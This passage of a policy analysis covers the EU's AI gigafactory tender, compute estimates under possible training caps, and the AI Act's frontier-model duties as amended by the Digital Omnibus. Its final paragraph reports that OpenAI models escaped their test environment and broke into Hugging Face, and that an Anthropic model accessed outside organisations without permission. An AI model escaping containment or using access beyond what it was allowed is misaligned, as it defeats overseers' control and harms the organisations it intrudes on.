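The public buyers have already accepted that another government can restrict how the sites are used. Under the June slides, a consortium that buys American chips must comply with any US limits on their use, and consortia can hardly avoid American chips at present. The slides also restrict users to like-minded countries. EuroHPC was willing to plan sites on these terms, which is some evidence that the EU does not treat unrestricted use as essential. However, these terms differ from limits on frontier AI, because the American limits concern who gets the chips, and a European customer could normally still train a model of any size.

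Under the contracts, each gigafactory will also have a public governance body, with one representative of the Commission and one from each national authority that buys computing time. Its tasks include monitoring the project's finances and whether banks will continue to support it. Officials with that job will worry about anything that drives customers away, even if the Commission's own money is safe. This worry seems a more plausible source of resistance to limits than the €1 billion, but none of these bodies exists yet.

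### Pledges, deadlines and bids

The eighteen member states in the procurement agreement have not all promised the same thing. Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* lists them by size of site:

- **Large sites:** Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain are candidates to host one.
- **Medium sites:** the Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, France and Poland are candidates to host one. Croatia, Estonia, Hungary, Ireland, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia and Sweden would contribute money.

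Five candidates are competing for three large sites, so at least two governments will not get one unless a bid spans several countries. On the day the tender opened, France announced that it would order €100 million of computing time from a site on its soil, the minimum needed to match the EU's first payment for a medium site. Several states can share the matching sum, so a country with a small budget can take part.

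The national pledges are less firm than the EU's €1 billion. They were only indicative when the tender opened and were to become binding six weeks before bids closed. Some governments had hoped to pay with money from the EU's pandemic recovery fund, for which the Council of the EU (2025) had set conditions. In a March 2026 letter, the German industry association KI Bundesverband (2026) warned that this would be very difficult, because governments had to sign contracts for the recovery money by June and pay it out by August. EuroHPC opened the tender on 30 July, after the deadline for signing contracts.

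On 22 October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the Commission had moved the deadline from 12 November to 3 December after receiving no bids. The lack of bids was probably less serious than it sounds, because three weeks remained before the original deadline and companies bidding for contracts of this size have little reason to submit early. EuroHPC has not confirmed the report.

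Late national money explains the extension to 3 December at least as well. Governments had to make their pledges binding six weeks before the deadline, so the extension gave them three more weeks, until 22 October, the day of the report. EuroHPC JU gave this reason on 5 November, when it moved the deadline for medium sites again, to 4 February 2027. If the six-week rule still applies, governments have until 24 December. The states' half of the first phase, at least €400 million for medium sites, is therefore not yet fully binding.

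EuroHPC also told everyone who had started or submitted a bid to redo it through a new link, for technical reasons. It did not say in the notice whether it had received any complete bids by then.

Few bidders have made themselves known. The Nordic-Baltic group, with sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, has until February if it bids for a medium site, the category all four countries signed up for. The German cloud company Polarise (2026) said in August that it intended to bid as part of a consortium. The Spanish group had to meet the December deadline. Economía Digital described it in September as far from ready. On 18 November, about two weeks before the deadline, Segre's *Aprovada la venda del sòl per a la gigafactoria d’IA* (2026) reported that the Catalan government had approved the sale of more than 132,000 square metres of land for the site.

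No count of the bids for large sites had been published by 5 December 2026, two days after bidding closed. A low number would not be surprising, even after dozens of informal proposals in 2025, because a formal bidder must have an average turnover of more than €200 million a year, have recently built and run an AI data centre of at least 5 megawatts, and commit to expanding while the public money for the expansion is still uncertain. If there were fewer than three good bids for large sites, the public stake will be smaller than even the firm figures suggest.

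### What the next budget and a new law could change

The EU's 2028–2034 budget, which the member states have not yet agreed on, will determine whether the public stake stays at around €2 billion or grows towards €10 billion. If they cut the gigafactory money, the sites could remain at their first-phase size, with a combined required minimum of 220,000 H100-equivalents instead of 600,000. The consortia would then depend even more on commercial customers.

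The budget talks may also affect the politics before any money arrives. Officials who want the €4 billion will have to argue that Europe needs very large computing sites, which would make it awkward for them to also support a cap on what those sites can do. In September 2025 von der Leyen told the European Parliament that the EU was "massively investing" in gigafactories, though it had not yet bought any computing time. A much smaller programme would now embarrass her. If the stake has influenced the EU's position so far, it has more likely done so through hopes for the next budget than through the money in this one.

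The Commission has also proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act. When it announced the plan in April 2025, it aimed to at least triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years, partly by removing obstacles such as slow permits and difficult access to land and electricity. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the law. It would mostly make it easier for companies to build data centres, so it would affect the amount of public money at stake only indirectly.

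Easier permits would make a winning consortium more likely to deliver, so the public buyers would be more likely to have to pay. They would also make it easier to build data centres without public support. According to the Commission's impact assessment for the Act, cited by Open Future, owners of new European data centres often lease the space to Amazon, Microsoft and Google because these contracts bring a faster return. If many more such sites were built, public bodies could buy computing time from any of them and would depend less on a particular gigafactory. A compute cap would then affect more companies in Europe, and the private owners, having paid for their sites in advance, would have a much stronger financial reason to oppose it than the governments that buy from them.

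## Whether limits on frontier development would hurt the gigafactories

Strict limits would damage the public stake, as premise 2 claims, but lenient ones mostly would not. A cap well below the size of today's largest training runs would take customers away from the gigafactories and weaken the case for building them at all. A cap just above that size would not restrict the gigafactories but would hold back their larger American competitors.

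### How large a model a gigafactory could train

The most a site can train depends on how many chips it has, how fast they are, how much of that speed they reach in practice, and how long the run lasts:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time.

An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. Chips spend part of a run waiting for data or for each other, so 40% utilisation is a reasonable assumption. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds. If one customer had the whole of a large gigafactory for that long, it could perform

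100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

The table repeats the calculation for JUPITER and for the minimum sizes in the tender.

| Site | H100-equivalents | FLOP in 90 days | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | Time to match Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER | 24,000 | 7.5 × 10^25 | 12 days | 20 months |
| Large site, first phase | 40,000 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 7 days | 12 months |
| Medium site, full size | 75,000 | 2.3 × 10^26 | 4 days | 6 months |
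| Large site, full size | 100,000 | 3.1 × 10^26 | 3 days | 5 months |

JUPITER takes much longer here than the ten weeks it would need if it ran at its theoretical peak with less precise numbers. The other rows also depend on the assumed utilisation and training time. A full large site would reach only 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP at 30% utilisation for 60 days, but would match Grok 4's training compute at 50% for 120 days. Training with 8-bit numbers could roughly double any of these compute totals.

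A customer with a smaller site could train for longer, but this soon stops being worthwhile. In Epoch AI's model of the longest worthwhile training run, chips and algorithms keep improving, so a developer who starts later with better ones may finish first. JUPITER could match Grok 4 in 20 months, but the resulting model would be out of date by the time it was finished.

Within two weeks, every site in the table would pass 10^25 FLOP, the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. Developers who train large models there should therefore expect to face the Act's strictest duties, which do not forbid training such models.

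Some "large" gigafactories may also be less useful for a single training run than their total compute suggests. EuroHPC JU lets a consortium spread a large gigafactory over several sites, as long as one of them has 75,000 H100-equivalents. Unless the consortium can train one model across several sites, its largest run would be the size of a medium gigafactory's.

### Fewer chips than the announcement suggested

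In February 2025 the Commission spoke of about 100,000 of the latest AI chips per site. The tender requires the capacity of 100,000 H100s, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, so a smaller number of newer chips is enough. A consortium could meet the requirement for a large site with about 43,000 of Google's TPUv7 chips, each equivalent to 2.3 H100s.

A site with 100,000 TPUv7s would have 230,000 H100-equivalents and could perform about 7 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, more than it took to train Grok 4. A site at the tender's minimum would need more than 90 days to match Grok 4's training compute.

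Consortia may build more than the minimum, since EuroHPC sets no upper limit on size. It also wants them to install current hardware and scores them higher if they do. A large site must have 150 megawatts of power for its computing equipment, unless the bidder can justify less. Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data centre in Tennessee, uses roughly 0.9 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that rate, 150 megawatts would power about 170,000 H100-equivalents.

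The budget suggests a gigafactory closer to the minimum size. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the New Carlisle data centre at $35 billion for about 700,000 H100-equivalents, or $50,000 each. At that price, 100,000 would cost $5 billion, close to EuroHPC's estimate of €4–5 billion for a whole gigafactory. Computing gets cheaper every year, so the same money should buy more by 2028, but competitors will benefit too.

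### Compared with the largest clusters

According to Epoch AI's list of the largest AI data centres, Colossus 1 was the largest in September 2024, with 100,000 H100-equivalents, the same number a large gigafactory must have at full size. The largest site's capacity has since doubled about every seven months. Meta's Prometheus site had reached 760,000 by late May 2026, and Epoch AI projected 1.1 million for Colossus 2 in July.

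In November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* described Colossus 2 as the world's largest AI data centre and put Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7% of its capacity. If Colossus 2 has the projected 1.1 million H100-equivalents, Horinger has about 77,000, almost the same as a full medium gigafactory. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks New Carlisle first by electrical power, at 1,037 megawatts, and Colossus 2 second, at 946. Each has more than six times the power that EuroHPC requires of a large gigafactory.

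The gap will probably be wider by the time the gigafactories open. The Commission's target is mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026). Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2028, about 90 times as many as the first phase of a large gigafactory.

Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expressed the same growth in training runs. In December 2025 the largest site could complete more than 20 GPT-4-scale runs a month, and Lee expected Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to manage over 225 a month by the end of 2027.

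Frontier training at a gigafactory would still be possible. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, and a large site could perform that much computation in about ten weeks even in its first phase. But a European developer would lack the computing power to test many ideas before the final training run and to serve customers afterwards. Epoch AI estimates from OpenAI's disclosures that the company has about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, equal to 17 large gigafactories at their minimum size.

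### A cap at 10^25 FLOP

If governments turned the AI Act's threshold into a ban on training models with more than 10^25 FLOP, the limit would still be ten times as high as the cap in MIRI's draft treaty.

A large gigafactory could complete the largest training run allowed under the limits in three days, or about 30 such runs in 90 days. There would still be enough work to keep it in use, but it would no longer have an advantage in training, because the JUPITER supercomputer could complete the same run in 12 days. The Council's argument that Europe needs gigafactories to go beyond middle-range models would no longer hold, which would remove part of the case for the €4 billion that the EU has yet to approve.

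The direct loss of business depends on how much of the site's capacity had gone to forbidden runs and how much of that the owner could rent to someone else. If s is the first share, r is the second, and p is the fall in the market price of computing time, then

remaining revenue = (1 − s × (1 − r)) × (1 − p).

To take invented numbers, suppose that 20% of the capacity had gone to forbidden runs and the owner could re-let three-quarters of it. Revenue would fall by 5% if prices held steady, but by 24% if they also fell by 20%. Most of the loss could therefore come from lower prices, although long contracts, such as those with the public buyers, would protect the owner from some of it.

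Computing prices are most likely to fall if the cap applies worldwide. The owners of the huge American clusters would then have to find other uses for them, and some would compete for the gigafactories' customers. How far prices would fall is unclear. According to Epoch AI, most AI computing power probably does not go to frontier AI, so there is a large market to absorb the extra supply. If the cap applied only in Europe, prices would hardly move, but customers with large runs would switch to the gigafactories' foreign competitors.

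The effect would also depend on how the limit counted compute. Many customers will want to fine-tune a model, which means training an existing one a little further on their own data. This usually takes a tiny fraction of the original compute, so a cap that counted only new training would not affect it. But if the cap also counted the original compute, a hospital could not lawfully adapt a large model to its patient records, and the gigafactories would lose a much bigger group of customers.

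This is the case in which premise 2 is right. The sites would be too large for the training that remained legal, though they would survive if they had enough other work.

### A cap at 10^27 FLOP

A cap at 10^27 FLOP would be twice the estimated compute used to train Grok 4. A large gigafactory of the minimum size would need more than nine months to reach it. A site would need about 320,000 H100-equivalents to reach it in 90 days, so a consortium could build three times the required minimum before the cap became a problem.

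The largest American sites would quickly reach a cap of 10^27 FLOP: a cluster of 1.1 million H100-equivalents could do so in under four weeks. Hyperion at its planned size could perform a 90-day run about 37 times as large as a large gigafactory could at full capacity, but the cap would limit the largest legal run anywhere to only about three times the gigafactory's.

So the gigafactories would lose nothing and gain on their rivals if the cap applied in the United States and China. A purely European cap at this level would change very little for them. Even under a worldwide cap, American developers would keep their advantage in experiments and in chips for serving customers, so the three-to-one ratio overstates how close a European developer would get.

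A cap at this level would constrain Europe's private sites more. Epoch AI lists one in Sines, Portugal, that the cloud company Nscale owns and Microsoft uses. It had about 32,000 H100-equivalents in April 2026, and Epoch AI expects it to have 470,000 by the end of September 2027. At that size, it could perform about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days.

The advantage would also shrink over time. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. If consortia kept replacing their chips with faster ones, a fixed cap would eventually restrict the gigafactories too. A financially minded government should therefore favor a fixed cap less if it expects its site to expand through the 2030s than if it expects the site to stay at its minimum size.

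### A limit on capability

A third kind of limit would forbid developers to go beyond a certain level of capability, however much compute they used, until they had shown adequate safeguards. The American companies proposed limits of this kind in autumn 2026, but these are not yet binding.

The number of chips in a gigafactory is a poor guide to whether a limit on model capability would affect it. A limit near the level of the best current models would stop the leading developers first. It would not initially affect a gigafactory whose customers were a year behind, and European developers would have time to catch up. But as algorithms improve, a site of fixed size can train more capable models every year, so its customers could reach the limit later without new hardware.

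The effect also depends on whether the limit applies to training or to release. A ban on releasing a model would stop a gigafactory from offering it as a service, even if the developer had trained it in the United States. The gigafactory's owner would lose some sales if customers wanted only the newest models, but few if they would accept approved ones, because competitors could not offer the banned models either.

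My best guess is that a capability limit in the 2020s would help or hurt the gigafactories only slightly. Its effect is the hardest of the three to predict, because nobody has said where the limit would be or how a regulator would measure it.

### Who would use the computing time

Training a frontier model is one of many things a customer could do at a gigafactory. EuroHPC sorts the services into three layers:

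- **Layer 1** gives expert users direct access to the chips, storage and network, with software for scheduling their work. EuroHPC has research institutions and companies with strong AI teams in mind.
- **Layer 2** adds a managed platform, with programming tools already installed and help with tracking experiments. It is for scientists and developers who want to build or fine-tune models without looking after the machines.
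- **Layer 3** consists of ready-made services, such as access to a model that the site already runs, translation, or the analysis of documents. EuroHPC expects public administrations and small firms to use it, since they need no AI expertise of their own.

A company about to train a frontier model would mostly want Layer 1. The public buyers will not order that layer separately. They will pay the Layer 2 price for a combined allocation and decide how much direct access to take. Layer 3 is to make up 40% of their first purchase at a large site and 50% at a medium one, though the buyers may deviate from this by up to 10%. Layer 3 is almost entirely inference, which means running a finished model to answer questions or do other work, so a cap on training would not affect it.

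Commercial customers matter more because they have to fill most of each site, and there are doubts about whether enough exist. Deutsche Telekom has sold out the first stage of its AI data centre in Munich and is doubling the number of chips, with 20 megawatts of power and an investment of almost €250 million, according to Bernhard's *Ausverkauft*. Yet its chief executive, Timotheus Höttges, has set conditions for bidding for a 150-megawatt gigafactory because he thinks the tender promises too little use of the site.

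*Vodafone und Ionos verlassen Hochtiefs KI-Konsortium* (Seyfferth, 2026) cites a Handelsblatt report that two other possible bidders, the telecoms operator Vodafone and the cloud company Ionos, have quit the consortium led by the builder Hochtief. Companies leave consortia for many reasons, so this is only weak evidence of low demand.

Low demand has opposite implications for premise 2. If a gigafactory cannot find enough customers of any kind, that shortage is a bigger problem for its owners than a compute cap. But a site with few customers depends heavily on each of them, and if the largest trained frontier models, a strict cap could determine whether the site survived.

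### American cloud companies as anchor customers

An anchor customer is a large, early buyer whose commitment makes a facility financially viable. The public bodies are to be one such customer at each gigafactory, and EuroHPC explicitly allows the big American cloud companies to be others. It reasons that they can help a site start operating sooner and cover its costs, particularly in the first phase. It expects bidders to bring letters of intent or signed contracts from future customers, and these companies are among the few that could commit to using tens of thousands of chips.

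EuroHPC generally requires gigafactories to be under European control and to keep their data in the EU. However, anchor customers can run their own part of the site as they like, and the services they sell from it may be exempt from those requirements. In return, the consortium must present a plan, with dates, for attracting a broader range of European customers.

Open Future criticises this arrangement because the EU wants the gigafactories to reduce Europe's dependence on a few American companies, yet those companies are the most likely to have enough demand to make the sites viable. Open Future also objects to building so far ahead of demand. The EU is betting that European companies, researchers and public institutions will want very large computing sites, and this pushes them towards the kind of AI that needs such sites.

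The first criticism is convincing for the early years. Whether it stays convincing depends on the plans for finding European customers, which EuroHPC will have to judge before anyone knows if they work. The second criticism seems right about the direction of the push but may overstate its strength, because a consortium that finds no demand for large training runs can split the same chips among hundreds of smaller customers.

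If American cloud companies rent much of the capacity, a cap on training would probably hurt the gigafactories less. These companies have far larger sites at home, so they have little reason to do their biggest training runs on 40,000 H100-equivalents in Europe. They would more likely use the capacity to serve European customers who want quick responses or local data storage. This is a guess about their plans, and a cloud company could sublet its share to a developer who wants to train a large model.

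EuroHPC would know who was using the chips. The consortium must screen all the site's users, including those who rent through an anchor customer, and each gigafactory's public governance body will regularly review what types of users it has. EuroHPC designed these checks to protect European security, and they do not measure the size of training runs. But a regulator enforcing a cap could build on them, so compliance might cost a gigafactory less than it would cost an ordinary data centre.

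### The Frontier AI Grand Challenge

Judging by their likely customers, the gigafactories would suffer little harm from most limits, but there is good evidence that the EU wants somebody to train frontier models in Europe. EuroHPC defines a gigafactory as a site that can handle "very large AI models" from development to large-scale use. If a public buyer needs to train a large foundation model (a general model that others can adapt), the consortium must try to give that buyer priority and a single undivided block of chips. The clause only requires best efforts, but EuroHPC would hardly have included it if it expected public users only to fine-tune models.

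The Commission has also started a frontier project of its own. European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) announced the Frontier AI Grand Challenge on 13 February 2026, a competition with a single winner. The terms were:

- The model must have a capacity equivalent to at least 400 billion parameters.
- It should outperform the best existing systems on a range of tasks.
- It must be open, so that public authorities, scientists and companies can use it.
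- The winner gets up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's total computing capacity for a year.

Virkkunen presented the competition at the AI summit in New Delhi a week later. The same announcement, *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (European Commission, 2026), invited European developers to join an expert forum on frontier AI. On 19 June the Commission chose EUROPA as the winner. The consortium, led by the Italian company Domyn, plans a model in all 24 official EU languages. Virkkunen said the project would show that Europe can "match the best" (*Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, European Commission, 2026).

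The computing time on offer is small for that ambition. If all of EuroHPC's machines together had three times JUPITER's capacity, 2.5% would be 1,800 H100-equivalents. Over a year, at 40% utilisation, they would perform

1,800 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP,

less than a twentieth of Grok 4. To match Grok 4 with a 2.5% share, EuroHPC would need about 1.6 million H100-equivalents in total. EUROPA may find more computing power elsewhere, and EuroHPC's own capacity is growing: EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) dates the arrival of Alice Recoque, its second exascale machine, to 2027. Neither is likely to close a gap of that size.

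A model with 400 billion parameters is nevertheless within reach. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter and each piece of text:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters in use × pieces of text.

If EUROPA used all 400 billion parameters on each of 10 trillion pieces of text, training it would take 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about what the prize could provide. The Commission recommends a mixture of experts, a design that needs less compute because it uses only some of the parameters for each piece. If EUROPA used 40 billion at a time, training it would take 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, somewhat less than DeepSeek-R1 took.

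A cap at 10^27 FLOP would not affect such a project. A cap at 10^25 would permit the design that uses less compute but forbid the other, and MIRI's proposed cap of 10^24 would forbid both. The Commission could therefore lose a frontier project under the strictest proposals even before any gigafactory exists. It would mainly lose the credit for having promised the project, since EUROPA will train on supercomputers that the EU has already bought.

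## What the AI Act demands of frontier models, and what has been loosened

The EU's rules for the most capable AI models are at least as strict in December 2026 as they were when the Commission launched InvestAI, and since August the AI Office has had the power to enforce them. Over the same period, lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI by 12 to 16 months, and the Commission abandoned a separate law on liability. The rules for frontier models mostly contradict premise 4, that support for binding limits has fallen, though the postponement and the abandoned law may make it look right to anyone who follows the headlines about the AI Act.

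### Which models face the strictest rules

Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, have a policy on copyright and publish a summary of the material used to train it. Developers of models with systemic risk have further duties. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a model has systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning roughly that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if it took more than 10^25 FLOP to train.

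A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will, so the AI Office may hear of a large training run before it is finished. The developer can argue at the same time that its model is harmless despite its size. If the Commission is not convinced, *Article 52* of the AI Act requires it to reject the argument, and the strict duties apply. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. It then considers other criteria, such as the number of users and capability test results.

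The threshold is a rough proxy for capability, and lawmakers knew it would become outdated. *Recital 111* calls for adjustments as algorithms improve and hardware becomes more efficient. The European Commission can make them through a delegated act, a detailed rule that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months (or six, if either asks for more time).

Raising the threshold would be a much easier way to loosen the rules than amending the Act. If the Commission raised it to 10^26 FLOP, every model trained with 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP would fall outside the presumption, and the Commission would have to designate any dangerous ones individually. It has not raised the threshold, which is still 10^25 in its official copy of Article 51.

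Keeping the compute threshold fixed has made the rule stricter in one respect, because developers use more compute every year and more of them pass it. But better algorithms let developers build a dangerous model with less compute. A fixed threshold may therefore miss a few dangerous small models while covering many harmless large ones, so the power to designate individual models matters.

### Four duties for models with systemic risk

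Article 55 of the Act gives developers of these models four further duties:

- **Evaluation:** They must test the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which people try to make it misbehave.
- **Risk reduction:** They must assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release or use.
- **Incident reports:** They must tell the AI Office about serious incidents, and what they might do about them, "without undue delay".
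- **Security:** They must protect the model, and the computers that hold it, against theft and attack.

None of these duties sets a limit on acceptable risk. A developer that tests its model, finds a danger and reduces it somewhat may have complied, and the AI Office would need to show that the developer did too little. The duties combine disclosure with risk assessment, and neither can stop a model by itself.

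### The code of practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains in much more detail how to comply. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the deadline in the Act. The chapter on safety and security is only for models with systemic risk. A company that signs it promises to:

1. decide in advance which levels of risk it will accept;
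2. test for at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation;
3. send the AI Office a report on each model by the time it releases it;
4. go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

The last promise goes further than the Act because it covers development as well as release. A company that judged its model's risks unacceptable would have to hold the model back or add safeguards. However, the company sets the acceptable level of risk and decides whether the model has exceeded it, so the promise is much weaker than a requirement to get a licence from a regulator.

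OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral were among the first to sign the code, in the summer of 2025. SpaceXAI, then called xAI, signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Four of the five developers with the most computing capacity thus accepted the safety and security chapter, which matters most here. Meta must still obey the Act and show by other means that it does.

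Companies can also sign a separate code on labelling AI-generated content. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports more than 180 signatories, but that code does not address the dangers of frontier models.

The experts were still drafting the main code when the Commission launched InvestAI, so changes between drafts are a small test of premise 4. In the third draft, of March 2025, they moved large-scale discrimination from the risks that every signatory must assess to a list of optional ones, and several members of Parliament protested. This loosened the requirements on discrimination, but not those on loss of control or cyberattacks, the main dangers that proposals to limit frontier development address.

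The code is also likely to remain the main guide for some time. As of October 2026, the Commission had not asked Europe's standards bodies to write technical standards for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline. Companies that follow an official standard are legally presumed to comply, a presumption the code cannot give them.

### From a request for information to a withdrawal

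The AI Office can respond to a suspected breach in several steps. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai, matches them to the articles of the Act:

1. It can demand documents and information (Article 91).
2. It can evaluate the model itself and demand access to it (Article 92).
3. It can tell the developer to comply, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93).
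4. It can impose a fine (Article 101).

The Office does not have to take every step in order. Article 93 describes the third step as a request, but the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. In an extreme case, a developer could in theory keep selling the model and accept the fine, so the size of the fine matters. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The higher figure applies:

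maximum fine = max(0.03 × worldwide annual turnover, €15 million).

The two are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could have to pay €1.5 billion. That would hurt, but it may be less than the company would earn in Europe from a very successful model.

The power to withdraw a model makes the Act a binding limit, but only on release. Developers do not need permission before releasing a model, and the Act does not limit how large a model they can train. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A company could therefore train a model with 10^27 FLOP at a gigafactory without breaking any limit in the Act, as long as it notified the Commission. If the AI Office then found the model too dangerous, the office could keep it off the EU market, but the developer could still release it in the United States.

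The power of withdrawal was written into law before the Commission launched InvestAI. If support for binding limits has fallen since then, this power or the duties it enforces should have been weakened.

### The withdrawn liability directive

The first apparent retreat came on 11 February 2025, the day von der Leyen launched InvestAI. The Commission's 2025 work programme, adopted that day, included a plan to withdraw the AI Liability Directive, and the Commission formally dropped the proposal later that year. It had proposed the directive in 2022 to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue for damages. A court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system. In some cases it could also have presumed that the company's fault had caused the harm, so that the victim did not have to prove how the AI had worked.

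The withdrawal was a loss for people who wanted stronger rules on AI. Liability also gives developers a reason to prevent harm, since they expect to pay for it. But the directive would not have given anyone the power to stop a model from being trained or released, so it does not count as a binding limit.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive still lets people claim compensation for defective AI without proving fault, although it covers fewer kinds of harm than the abandoned proposal. Lawmakers adopted the directive in 2024. It treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

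The timing also counts against the claim that InvestAI caused the withdrawal, because the Commission must have prepared its work programme before the launch. At most, the two decisions reflect the same priorities.

### The promise not to stop the clock

In July 2025, after dozens of European companies had asked for a pause in the AI Act, the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that there would be no pause, no grace period and no stopping of the clock. But on 19 November, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which would delay the Act's rules for high-risk uses.

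The assurance meant very little for those uses, but the Commission kept its word on general-purpose models. Their developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, and the AI Office's power to enforce them began a year later, both on the dates in the original Act. Postponing these dates would have been the simplest way for the EU to spare frontier developers, and the companies' request had given it an opportunity to do so.

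### What the omnibus delayed, dropped and added

Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The Council followed on 29 June, and the law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules were due to begin.

The table compares the dates in the original Act with those in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

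| Rule | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable labels from AI systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| National test environments for new AI systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
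| Duties of general-purpose model developers | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Enforcement of those duties by the AI Office | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Compliance of models released before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |

The official reason for the high-risk delays was that technical standards and national regulators were not ready.

Lawmakers also cut some requirements permanently. Companies must still take measures to help their staff learn about AI, but they no longer have to ensure that staff understand it well enough. Makers of AI-enabled machinery will follow safety rules under the EU's machinery law instead of most of the AI Act, though the Commission must write equivalent requirements into that law by August 2028. More medium-sized companies get simplified procedures. The duty to train staff had applied since February 2025, so *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent online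 guide, is mostly but not entirely right that the law rolled back nothing already in force.

Other changes made the Act stricter. From 2 December 2026 it bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that can foreseeably be made to produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards.

Lawmakers loosened some rules less than the Commission had proposed. The Commission wanted to remove companies' duty to train staff. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reported during the negotiations that Parliament objected, and the final law kept a weaker duty as a result. The Commission also wanted to give existing systems six more months to add machine-readable labels, and lawmakers gave them four. The Commission's greater eagerness to deregulate fits the suspicion that any influence of the investment would be strongest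 in the Commission, but it fits many other explanations too.

### What the omnibus did to the frontier rules

The omnibus does not amend the threshold or the duties of model developers (Articles 51 to 55), the AI Office's powers over models (Articles 88 to 94), or the fines (Article 101). The obligations of developers of models with systemic risk therefore did not change when the omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026.

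Three smaller changes do affect frontier developers. One loosens the rules slightly. Under the original Article 56, the Commission could formally approve a code of practice and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. The omnibus removes that power because, in the lawmakers' view, the codes have limited legal effect and do not need such approval. The Commission has lost a possible way to pressure companies that refuse to sign, such as Meta. It can still write its own common rules if it finds the code inadequate.

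Another change strengthens the AI Office on paper by requiring the EU to give it "adequate resources". But the clause applies "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so it does not guarantee the Office any extra staff.

The largest change is to the supervision of AI systems, the products people use, rather than the models they run on. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that runs on OpenAI's GPT models. The AI Office already had powers over systems whose developer also made the underlying model. It is now the only supervisor of those systems, except in areas such as policing, banking and critical infrastructure, and it also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

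The omnibus spells out what the Office may do with these systems. Its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until a company complies. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion a year, that is

0.05 × €50 billion ÷ 365 ≈ €6.8 million a day.

The Office can use these new tools to enforce the rules on systems, such as the bans and the labelling duties, but not the duties on systemic risk, for which it still has to rely on its older powers over models. Even so, the Commission is unlikely to have wanted to protect frontier developers from supervision, since it proposed to put more of their products under its own AI Office.

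### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff at the end of July, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. This is a small team to examine every frontier model on the market, though other parts of the Office also work on enforcement.

In July, before the Office had its powers, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Brando Benifei, who had led Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post and urged the Office to act more boldly. Later that summer, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had gained access to three outside organisations without permission.

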